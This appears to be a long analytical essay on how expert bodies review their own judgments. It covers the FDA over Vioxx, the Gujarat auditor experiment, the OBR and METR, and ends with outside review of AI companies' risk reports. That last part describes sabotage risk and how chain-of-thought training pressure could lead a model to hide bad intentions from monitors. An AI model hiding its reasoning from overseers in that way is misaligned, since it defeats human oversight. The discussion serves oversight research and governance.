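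Another order from May 2025 gave the Department of Energy a larger role in approving reactors. The department can authorise privately built test reactors outside its national laboratories without an NRC licence. If the department has tested a design and shown that it works safely, the NRC must offer a faster route to a commercial licence and concentrate on risks the department has not addressed. The department also promotes nuclear power, so a promoter does part of the safety check for these designs, much as one did before 1974.

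Supporters of the changes have a serious argument that a regulator that cares about its reputation will tend to be too cautious. Everyone learns of an accident at a reactor that the NRC licensed, but nobody can point to the harm from a safe reactor that it refused or delayed. Leaver's weaker regulators likewise chose the error that would stay hidden. A deadline might correct that, but it might also make a regulator approve applications it hasn't finished checking, and a commissioner who can lose the job for being slow has less reason to object.

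### Vioxx and the office that had approved it

The US drug regulator, the FDA, kept approval and later safety work in the same organisation. It approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In a trial published in 2000, about 0.4% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, against 0.1% on an older drug, naproxen. The comparison was hard to interpret because naproxen might have protected the heart. The FDA negotiated with Merck over a warning, and the label changed only in April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo.

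The FDA's Office of New Drugs approved medicines and had the main say in what to do if problems emerged later. A smaller office monitored the safety of drugs already on sale, but could only advise. David Graham, a scientist in the safety office, told a Senate committee in November 2004 that this was a conflict of interest, because staff who had approved a drug resisted evidence against it. He also said that superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions about Vioxx.

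Graham was a party to the dispute, and the delay had other causes. At the time, the FDA could not order a company to change a label. It could threaten to withdraw the drug's approval, but that was a drastic step over ambiguous evidence. The approval staff may also have been right to wait for a better trial. The Vioxx case shows how much depended on the judgment of people who had already declared the drug safe enough to sell, but it doesn't prove that they were protecting their reputation.

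The Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government on health, examined the system in *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006). It recommended giving the two offices joint authority over safety action after a drug was approved, and putting safety staff on the teams that reviewed new drugs. It did not recommend the separate safety agency that some members of Congress wanted. Whether to withdraw a drug depends on its benefits as well as its risks, and the approval staff knew more about the benefits.

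In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order safety studies and label changes. Two years later, the FDA's safety office and the office that approves drugs agreed that the safety office would have an equal voice in major decisions about drugs already on sale. But both offices still report to the director of the same drug centre, who settles their disagreements. The advice therefore comes from people who did not make the original decision, but the final ruling stays within the organisation that approved the drug.

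A dispute over the diabetes drug Avandia tested the new arrangement in 2010. The head of the safety office wanted it off the market because of evidence that it caused heart attacks, while the head of the approval office wanted to keep it. Janet Woodcock, the director of the drug centre, severely restricted it, and the FDA published the conflicting memos so outsiders could see the arguments on both sides. In 2013, after independent researchers re-examined a key trial and found no increase in heart attacks, the FDA lifted most of the restrictions. The approval office's view held up better in this case, so although an approval office can be too loyal, a safety office can also be too suspicious.

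### The Gujarat experiment

The FDA's safety office was too close to the people it checked. Using a separate company could fix this, but if the organisation under review hires that company, it can choose a lenient one. Economists have tested for this problem directly in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visited three times and measured pollutants in the air and wastewater. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the state could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the work should have cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

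Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state pollution regulator to change the system for two years. They took 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for the new rules, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
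2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about the re-checks but not when or where they would happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

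The re-checks also let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the factories' actual emissions. Towards the end of the experiment, they sent the same engineers to a sample of factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported airborne particles within the legal limit at 93% of these factories, and between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of the factories. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

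The pattern was similar when the researchers combined all the pollutants. The table gives approximate figures. Its last two rows are calculated from the published results, on the assumption that the engineers' readings are correct.

| | Factory chose and paid | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings actually within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Readings reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Share of violations that auditors passed | at least 65% | at least 14% |
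| Chance that a reported pass was a real one | at most 66% | at most 92% |

Under the old rules, an auditor's pass was weak evidence of compliance. It raised the probability that a reading met the standard from 56% to 66% at most. The regulator's officials already thought the audits useless for enforcement and gave most of them only a cursory review. The reform made the reports much more informative but did not stop false reporting. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, while the engineers found 14% there.

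Some audit firms, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, worked under both systems at once. They were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at factories under the new rules than at factories under the old ones. The reform is therefore unlikely to have worked only by attracting more honest firms. Duflo and colleagues also set out to test a claim from earlier psychological research that auditors who are close to their clients' interests cannot be impartial, and this result counts against it.

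About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which cut their pollution but often remained over the limit. These factories were the most likely to be punished if their pollution was reported accurately. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the utilities in more than 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% when pollution exceeded the limit by less than 50%.

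The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the fall shrank to about 0.11 standard deviations. They thought those readings were genuine because the same factories had a history of violations.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, which suggests that paying for accuracy had its own effect. But the bonus began for everyone under the new rules at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than the random comparison. The changes also seem to depend on each other. A randomly assigned auditor can still make up the numbers if the fee is too low to cover the work, and a well-paid one can still take a bribe if nobody re-checks.

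Although each factory has only a 20% chance of a re-check, an auditor who repeatedly falsifies results is likely to face at least one. If the auditor falsifies results at ten factories and the re-checks are independent, the chance that at least one of those factories is re-checked is about 89%. One discrepancy proves little because pollution varies from day to day, but that variation doesn't explain readings that are consistently lower than the re-checks.

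The experiment is a limited guide to expert bodies in general. The auditors' stake was mostly financial, and they were measuring something physical that another engineer could measure again, whereas no instrument can settle whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the benefits could fade, for example if the engineers who did the re-checks began to collude with the auditors. They put the gain at about $6,000 per factory after costs, but describe the figure as far from definitive.

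India has since adopted one part of this design nationally. The environment ministry's August 2025 rules create a class of registered auditors and provide for assigning them at random (Policy Circle, *Environment Audit Rules 2025*). A government-appointed agency will certify the auditors and monitor their performance (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*). Critics argue that unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility (Law and Other Things, *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*). If the Gujarat results are a guide, how well the rules work will depend largely on whether the fee covers the work and whether anyone repeats the measurements.

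### Agencies that choose their own reviewers

A factory wants a lenient auditor so that it can avoid a penalty. A government agency faces no such penalty, but it may want outside scientists to endorse a decision it has already made. In *How Not to Design Expert Bureaucracy*, Wagner (2025) examines how US health and environmental agencies use peer review, in which outside experts assess the science behind a decision. She argues that political officials have too much control over these reviews.

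Officials can decide whether to hold a review, when to hold it, who the reviewers are, and what questions they answer. Early reviewers can change the analysis, but those who arrive near the end can do little except approve or undermine it. The law requires advisory committees to be "fairly balanced", but it doesn't define the term, and courts seldom enforce the requirement. At the EPA, reviewers' conflict-of-interest forms are confidential, and the public sees only summaries.

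In 2002, for example, the Bush administration rejected several people whom officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had nominated to a committee on childhood lead poisoning. It instead appointed a professor who had been an expert witness for the lead industry and a consultant to industry. A spokesperson replied to critics that every administration chose like-minded people. The new committee then rejected the agency's case for a stricter lead standard.

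The spokesperson had a point. Feinstein and Hemel, whose study Wagner draws on, randomly sampled 2,500 appointees to federal advisory committees and estimated the politics of 1,081 of them from their campaign donations. New members tended to share the politics of the administration that appointed them. On the committee that advises the EPA on clean air, the typical new member was liberal under Clinton, conservative under Bush and liberal again under Obama.

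This is good evidence that politics affects appointments, but it doesn't show how often politics changes the scientific advice. The sample covered all kinds of committees, including ones meant to represent interest groups, and more than half of the appointees had no donation record to analyse. A conservative toxicologist and a liberal one may interpret the same experiment the same way. Feinstein and Hemel also see a benefit in political control, because it lets an elected president counterbalance permanent officials.

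Career staff can choose friendly reviewers too. Government auditors found in 2003 that outside reviewers "overwhelmingly supported" the Fish and Wildlife Service's decisions on endangered species. Wagner sees this as a possible sign of friendly selection. The decisions may also have been good, and an outsider can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how the agency picked the reviewers. Wagner also says that records of peer review in general are so poor that honest reviews are hard to distinguish from arranged ones, so suspicion falls on all of them.

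Wagner mostly assembles other people's studies and press reports of abuses, so her evidence may overrepresent scandals. But she also cites two studies which concluded that the FDA consults outside committees mainly to find mistakes before it approves a drug, because approving a dangerous one would lead to a public inquiry. Officials who choose their own reviewers may therefore choose demanding ones if they expect their errors to be discovered later.

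### Credit ratings and the auditor's own interests

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower or the bank selling the debt usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into complicated investments and sought the top rating, AAA, for them. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* recounts that if one agency refused, a bank could try a competitor. Losing business hurt an agency immediately, while any penalty for an inaccurate rating would come years later and was unlikely to put the agency out of business.

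Scholl's article is an opinion piece, but some research supports the worry. Strobl and Xia, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board choose which agencies would issue some credit ratings, but the final law required only a study, and regulators never adopted the scheme. Scholl uses this history as a warning about AI companies that hire their own auditors. He also sees a drawback to random assignment, which a California proposal would apply to AI auditors. Auditors who receive clients whatever they do no longer have to compete, and competition is supposed to lead them to invent better tests. A bonus like the one in Gujarat, which rewarded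 auditors for accuracy when they could not win clients by being lenient, might partly solve this problem. But it requires a reliable measure of accuracy, which a new field lacks.

Even an auditor with no client to please has its own earlier opinions to defend, and more of them each year. If it has passed a company's accounts for five years, reporting a serious error in the sixth may mean admitting that it missed the same error before.

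Rotation is the usual remedy, because a new auditor has no old opinions about the client. The European Union generally requires large listed companies to change their audit firm after ten years, with some extensions. In the United States, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supported compulsory rotation in 2002, but Congress required only the individual partners in charge to rotate. A new firm knows less at first and may miss what an experienced one would notice. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to complicated businesses for longer than a year.

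An auditor's reputation doesn't always encourage leniency. A related study of the Gujarat market by the same researchers found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even under the old system. An auditor that relies on clients for work benefits from seeming flexible to them, while one that relies on a regulator or investors benefits from seeming strict. An auditor that relies on both may try to look strict in public and be accommodating in private.

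### Who checks the auditors

If every checker has interests of its own, each one needs another to check it, without end. The cost is still manageable. Suppose each level re-checks a random fifth of the work of the level below, and a re-check costs as much as the original check. The second level then adds 20% to the cost of the first, the third adds 4% and the fourth adds 0.8%. Even an endless series of levels would add only 25% in total.

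After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 as an outside inspector of the firms that audit listed companies, with the power to punish bad work. Listed companies and brokers pay for it through a compulsory levy, the SEC appoints its members, and Congress oversees the SEC. In 46% of the audits the board inspected in 2023, it found at least one serious deficiency, where the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The companies' accounts were not necessarily wrong, and the figure doesn't apply to audits in general because inspectors concentrate on risky ones. But without the inspections, outsiders would know much less about how weak the evidence for a clean opinion can be.

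An auditor of auditors needs to keep its plans secret, as the Gujarat engineers did by arriving unannounced. Between 2015 and 2017, people at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board was about to inspect, with help from current and former board employees. They went back over the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. Random selection would not have helped once the list had leaked. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019 over this and over cheating on internal training exams. Some of the board's employees had wanted jobs at KPMG, so the board needed protection from the same kind of relationship it was supposed to police.

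Adding more levels of review also does little to catch mistakes that every level makes. Suppose one checker misses 20% of errors and a second, working independently, misses 20% of those, so that 4% get past both. If half of the first checker's misses come from an assumption that the second also makes, 12% get past both, and adding more checkers with the same assumption can't bring the figure below 10%. The court's fingerprint expert in the Mayfield case came from outside the FBI and still repeated its mistake. A second checker with different training or a different method may therefore catch more errors than several who work like the first.

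Sometimes later events test a judgment without another reviewer. Anyone can compare old credit ratings with which borrowers defaulted, although this may only be possible years after investors needed to know. Drug regulators can follow patients, but if patients on a drug have more heart attacks, someone still has to work out whether the drug caused them. Where there is no such test, a re-check gives only another opinion. Outsiders then need to see both opinions and the reasons for them, as they could when the FDA published its disagreement over Avandia.

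## Making self-review more believable

Sometimes nobody outside an expert body can review its decisions. Outsiders may lack the specialist knowledge, the body may hold records it can't show them, or it may make more decisions than anyone has time to read. The body then has to check itself, but it can arrange the check so that its staff find more errors and have fewer chances to hide them. Outsiders must be able to see that it has done so, because they otherwise can't tell a careful private check from a careless one.

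### When people start having to explain themselves

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on accountability, which here means expecting to justify a judgment to someone else. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some wrote their private thoughts on each issue before marking their position on a scale, while others marked their position first. One group believed their answers were anonymous. The rest expected to defend their views to another participant, whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown.

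Coders rated the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A person who saw only one side of an issue scored 1, and a person who saw both sides and explained how the two were related scored about 5.

| Expected to explain their views to | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
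| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People gave the most complex answers when they hadn't yet taken a position and couldn't guess what the listener wanted to hear. If they knew the listener's politics, they shifted their stated opinions toward the listener's. Once they had taken a position, having to explain it made their thinking simpler, because they mostly looked for reasons why they were right. Taking a position had no such effect on people who answered anonymously. This is in some tension with Staw's idea that people defend earlier choices partly to satisfy themselves, though marking a scale is a much smaller commitment than investing a company's money.

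Everyone in the accountable groups knew before taking a position that they would have to explain it, so the warning alone did not keep them open-minded afterwards. The differences were also small on a seven-point scale, and complex thoughts can still be wrong.

Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the wider research on accountability in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999). The law professor Mark Seidenfeld drew on their review in *The Psychology of Accountability and Political Review of Agency Rules* (2001) to list four conditions that make people more careful: they know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, they don't know what their audience prefers, they think the audience has a legitimate reason to ask, and they expect it to judge how they reached the decision rather than whether it likes the result. People who learn only after committing themselves that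 they must explain a decision put their effort into defending it. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, which covers 266 experiments, is more favourable. It found many desirable effects but warned that the results don't always carry over to public bodies. In an experiment with professional regulators, summarised in Utrecht University's *Behavioral studies of public sector accountability*, accountability seemed to improve recall and stop people giving too much weight to the last thing they had heard. But *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising staff in a simulated meeting, found that accountability could lead them to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, even if it wasn't the most accurate. Staff in a real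 organisation usually know what their managers want to hear, so it is hard to give them a reviewer whose views they don't know. A body can come closer by choosing the reviewer at random and not announcing the name.

Review should therefore start before the body commits to a decision, while reviewers can still ask about options it hasn't yet rejected. Seidenfeld describes a US agency that wrongly assumes a new rule is too minor to need a full cost-benefit analysis. If the agency must write the analysis after settling on the rule, he expects its staff to defend the rule more strongly than the evidence warrants. When a body reopens an old decision, the original team is already committed to it, which is a good reason to give the review to other people.

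### Criteria fixed in advance

A body can write down, before it knows the result, what would count as failure. This removes the temptation to move the pass mark or pick whichever measure looks best. Medicine offers some evidence that doing so matters. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large trials that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded before and after researchers began to register each trial's main outcome in public. Seventeen of the 30 earlier trials reported a significant benefit, but only two of the 25 later ones did. Other changes between the two periods, such as in the quality of patients' ordinary care, may also have contributed to the difference.

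Fixed criteria don't help if the pass mark was too low from the start, as with the World Bank projects that had easy objectives. Events can also make a sensible criterion irrelevant. A body that wants to change a criterion should still publish the result under the original one, so that readers can judge whether the change was an excuse.

### Reviewers who don't know the first verdict

When different staff repeat a judgment without seeing the first one, they have no wish to defend it and can't be swayed by a colleague's opinion. The fingerprint examiners who unknowingly rejudged old cases repeated none of their four false matches. Tetlock and colleagues used a version of this safeguard when they tested their own theory. One of the two complexity scorers did not know the hypotheses or which group had written each answer, and the researchers used that person's score whenever the two disagreed.

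The second team needs the raw evidence, because a summary by the first team will reflect its conclusion. The two teams usually still have the same training and employer, so they can make the same mistakes and share a loyalty to the institution. A body can't hide a verdict that has been in the newspapers, and in a small organisation everyone may know who decided what. Outsiders also have to take the body's word that the second team didn't know the first verdict, unless the body keeps dated records that someone can inspect.

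### Recorded dissent

A committee that records disagreement gives up the united front that Visser and Swank described. The Bank of England, for example, publishes how each member of its nine-person Monetary Policy Committee voted on interest rates, so outsiders can see which decisions were close.

If the chair speaks first, members know what their audience thinks, and the experiments suggest that some will move towards that view. Members could instead write down their judgments separately before they meet. They must also believe that dissent won't hurt them. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts lists a reviewer's known tolerance of dissent among the things that could change what analysts say they think, or how they actually think.

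Members can still settle their differences privately before a recorded vote, and some may dissent just to look independent. A unanimous vote is also informative only if the members sometimes disagree. If a committee has approved 200 decisions without one dissent, outsiders learn almost nothing from another unanimous vote.

### The Office for Budget Responsibility scores its forecasts

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) makes the government's official forecasts for the economy and public finances, and the law requires it to assess their accuracy at least once a year. When a member of the House of Lords asked for the government's assessment of the OBR's accuracy, the Treasury minister pointed to the OBR's own evaluation (Parallel Parliament, *Office for Budget Responsibility*, 2026).

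The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) compares three predictions of government borrowing in the 2024–25 financial year with the actual figure of £152 billion.

| Date of prediction | Predicted borrowing | Spending above prediction | Tax and other receipts above prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | £116 billion | £216 billion | £180 billion |
| March 2023 | £85 billion | £101 billion | £35 billion |
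| March 2024 | £87 billion | £64 billion | About zero |

The two later forecasts were too low by £66 billion and £65 billion. Some of this was not a forecasting error, because the OBR has to assume that the government will keep to its stated policies, and in autumn 2024 a new government increased departmental spending. Inflation and interest rates also stayed higher than the OBR had expected.

The oldest prediction looks the most accurate because its errors nearly cancelled out. It underestimated both spending and receipts by enormous amounts, but missed borrowing by only £36 billion. A body that scored itself on borrowing alone could have presented this as a success. The OBR published the breakdown, so readers can see that the small error was mostly luck.

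Outsiders can trust the scores because they can calculate them themselves, by comparing the predictions the OBR published years earlier with the outcomes published by a separate body, the Office for National Statistics. The OBR therefore deserves little credit for admitting the £65 billion error, which it could not have hidden. Readers depend on the OBR much more for the explanation of the error than for its size.

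Readers also depend on the OBR to choose what to score. The July 2020 figure comes from a scenario that the OBR used instead of its official March 2020 forecast. It reasons that the March forecast came before anyone understood the scale of the pandemic, so comparing it with events would teach little. That is sensible, but the OBR chose the substitute after the event. It released the figures for the March forecast in supplementary tables, so a sceptical reader can use that forecast instead.

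Outcomes can't settle every dispute about the OBR's methods. Critics, including the New Economics Foundation think tank, argue that the OBR's "fiscal multipliers", which measure how much a change in taxes or spending raises or lowers demand in the economy, are too low and shrink too fast. The OBR usually starts by assuming that each extra £1 of government investment adds £1 of demand in the first year, while £1 of tax cuts adds 33p. In October 2024 it forecast growth of 2% for 2025, including about 0.6 percentage points of extra demand from the new budget. Growth was 1.4%. The OBR concluded that its multipliers were unlikely to have been too low.

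The evidence supports that conclusion only weakly. If the economy was weaker before the budget than the OBR realised, the budget could have added more than 0.6 points and growth would still have disappointed. Nobody can observe 2025 without the budget, so it is hard to be definitive, as the OBR acknowledges. One year of data also can't show whether the multipliers shrink too fast over the following four years. On this question, the OBR is judging its own method much as any other body would, although it has published enough for critics to challenge its judgment.

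Scoring by results also has a drawback. Seidenfeld reports that people who expect to be judged on outcomes tend to justify themselves more and stick more firmly to earlier choices. The OBR partly avoids this by describing what it changed, such as its assumption about how much a rise in energy prices raises other prices, so readers can assess its reasoning as well as its results.

Forecasting errors may also be unusually easy to admit, because everyone expects forecasters to be wrong. In November 2025 the OBR accidentally made its forecast available online before the Chancellor delivered the budget. Its chair, Richard Hughes, had kept his job through years of large forecasting errors but resigned over the early release. The OBR has since published its progress on the recommendations of the investigations that followed. Its openness about forecasting errors is therefore weak evidence of how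 it would handle an error that was embarrassing and easy to hide.

### METR corrects its estimates

METR, the group that evaluates AI models, had no later outcome to compare with its estimates, but other people could examine its methods. It estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need. METR gives each model about 230 tasks and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the time horizon, then:

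P(success) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*]

The number *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. A hypothetical model that completes 80% of four-hour tasks has a time horizon of 16 hours if *β* is 1, but only about 12 hours if *β* is 1.25. The penalty similarly inflated the time horizons of the strongest models. Correcting it reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

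METR then tested other choices it could reasonably have made, and most of them would also have lowered the estimates for recent models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours after the correction. Excluding the tasks that METR has made public lowered this to a little over seven hours. METR also estimated that allowing for errors in the human completion times might reduce the time horizon by 25% to 40%, though it was very unsure of this.

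METR had already revealed some of the weaknesses. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) disclosed that METR had measured how long people took on only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. Critics also used what METR published. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks in the original set took between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models improved during 2025. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outsider fitted a different model to the public data, and a statistician who works with METR welcomed the stress test in a discussion of the piece.

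When outsiders can repeat a body's calculations, the body has more reason to correct its own mistakes, because others may find them. But outsiders can repeat only the parts they can see. About 85% of METR's tasks are private, which helps keep AI developers from training their models on the answers. Critics can therefore redo the statistics, but they can't judge the quality of most of the tasks. METR believes the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty in its results, and it is also the part outsiders can examine least.

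The correction was also modest. METR's published margins of error often allow for a true value of double or half the estimate, so a 20% cut did not change its main message. Outsiders can take the correction as evidence that METR fixes technical mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence that METR would be as quick to announce an error that made its whole method look unsound.

### Random re-checks

Outsiders who don't have time to check everything can check a random sample. Suppose, for illustration, that a body makes 200 decisions and 15 contain errors it has not reported. Outsiders choose 20 at random and recognise every error they see. The chance that they pick none of the 15 is:

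(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (166/186) ≈ 0.19

They therefore have about an 81% chance of catching at least one error, but any given error has only a 10% chance of being in the sample.

The head of the body will have to answer for any hidden error, so has good reason to worry about the 81% chance that at least one is found. But an official deciding whether to report a particular mistake will think about the 10% chance that it is found. That would be too low to make the official report it under the earlier threshold model, where the penalty for exposure was four times the penalty for admission. Outsiders would have to re-check more than 50 of the 200 decisions, or make the penalty for exposure more than ten times the penalty for admission.

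The sample is more useful for estimating how common errors are than for finding them, since on average it would contain only 1.5 of the 15. Even a clean result would leave a lot of doubt, because a body with 26 errors would still have about a 5% chance of passing. If the outsiders recognise only half of the errors they see, their chance of catching at least one of the 15 falls from 81% to about 54%.

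For the check to work, the outsiders must choose from a complete list of the body's decisions, or the body can leave off its worst ones. They should choose only after the body has closed its files and reported any errors it knows about. Otherwise it can repair the chosen files, as KPMG did, or claim that it was about to report whatever the outsiders found.

### When outcomes are rare, disputed or secret

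Scoring predictions against events works for the OBR because new economic figures arrive every year, but it works badly for rare disasters. Suppose a regulator puts the chance of a serious accident at one in 1,000 a year, when it is really one in 100. Ten years without an accident would be 99% likely if the regulator's figure were right and 90% likely if the true figure were one in 100, so an accident-free decade is only weak evidence for the regulator's figure. An outsider would need about 300 accident-free years to reject the higher figure at the usual 5% level.

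The regulator could instead predict smaller events that happen more often, such as how many times a safety valve will stick. If valves stuck five times as often as it had predicted, outsiders would have reason to doubt its estimate for major accidents too. The valve failure at Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island was a warning of this kind. But predicting valve failures accurately wouldn't prove that the regulator had thought of every way an accident could start.

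Disputes can persist even when everyone accepts the same facts. The OBR and its critics agree on how much the economy grew in 2025, but not on how much it would have grown without the budget. A body and its critics could agree beforehand on what result would count against each side, which would at least stop both from reinterpreting the figures later. Such an agreement wouldn't help if they disagreed about how much risk is acceptable, as in the Klamath dispute, because measurements can't settle that question.

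A security agency or a company may have clear evidence about whether its decisions were right but have to keep it secret. It can still prove that it didn't change its criteria afterwards if it publishes a hash of the document containing them at the start. A hash is a short code computed from the document, and changing even one word would almost certainly produce a different code. When the document is released, anyone can check it against the hash. Until then, outsiders know only that a document exists, and the criteria in it might be worthless. The public can learn more only if someone from outside examines the records in confidence, and it then has to rely on that person's account.

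## Outside review of AI companies' own risk reports

AI companies keep much of the evidence about their most advanced models private. Since 2025, METR, the evaluation group that corrected its own time-horizon estimates, has read some of this evidence in confidence and published its opinion of the companies' conclusions. The effect such an opinion can have depends on who decides inside the company and whether they have already decided.

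### Who decides inside the companies

Anthropic's staff write a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. The version of the policy that took effect in July 2026 requires Anthropic to promptly report these decisions to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors.

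A report needs approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with competitors. Anthropic might argue, for example, that the industry's models pose a high risk but that its own models add little to that risk. Extra approval makes sense because a company could use this argument to excuse almost any risk that its rivals were also taking.

Anthropic may start using a stronger model internally between risk reports, and the next report must then discuss whether that decision still looks reasonable. The same officer is responsible for approving both the decision and the report, so this part of the report is self-review.

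At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. With so many readers, a false statement is more likely to be exposed. But many employees own shares in the company, and all of them depend on it for their jobs.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the decisions. Under commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk standards. This power is close to clearance, but the committee's members are directors of the organisation that controls the company.

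Google DeepMind also relies on an internal governance body, which must find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that has reached one of the company's danger thresholds, under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers write safety cases before large training runs. Developers would then have to make their safety argument before they had a finished model to defend. But they would have to predict the model's capabilities without the test results that make up most of the case for a release. If OpenAI handled these cases as it handles releases, its own leadership would sign off on them.

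### When Anthropic has to ask an outsider

Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't tell whether they agreed with it. A model crosses that threshold, roughly, if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress.

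Anthropic judges for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold for outside review. If it underestimated a model, it would also conclude that it didn't need an outside review, and so would skip the check most likely to reveal the mistake.

The trust can get around this problem. Since April 2026, it has had the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewer, according to the company's list of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It had not requested a review by the time of the August 2026 report. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary on that report, urged it to do so next time.

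Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers cover more kinds of conflict of interest than most such rules. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They should also have reputational reasons to be candid, so Anthropic excludes teams whose success depends entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish any criticism.

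However, the reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board and the trust, normally after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. They then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes that the review will eventually be finished before the board and the trust see the report. It argues in the same policy that the best arrangement for the whole industry would probably be for third parties to determine which companies' safety arguments are adequate, but it has not given any third party that power over its own models.

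### The pilot review of October 2025

The first Anthropic report that METR reviewed was about "sabotage risk", the danger that a model acting on its own could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote it in the summer of 2025, before its safety policy required such reports, and concluded that the risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. Anthropic (2025) described the reviews by METR and by an internal team as a pilot of a possible accountability process.

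METR began its review on 20 August and finished in late October. It received the unredacted report, a draft of the internal team's review and samples of test data, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions its assessment would depend on, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability.

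This list led to the most useful discovery of the review. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may stop writing them down but still have them. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Staff who already believed the first answer had little reason to check it until an outsider asked.

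METR could do less to verify the answers. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's responses and compare their accounts with those responses. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR managed to interview only one person before publication, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer models, and an employee who wanted to mislead METR might have succeeded.

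METR judged whether Anthropic had given honest reasons for its redactions, whether the company's interests justified the loss of transparency, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small, accurately marked and reasonable. But METR's conclusions depended on some hidden information about how the models differed, so it asked Anthropic to summarise that information, and Anthropic added a description.

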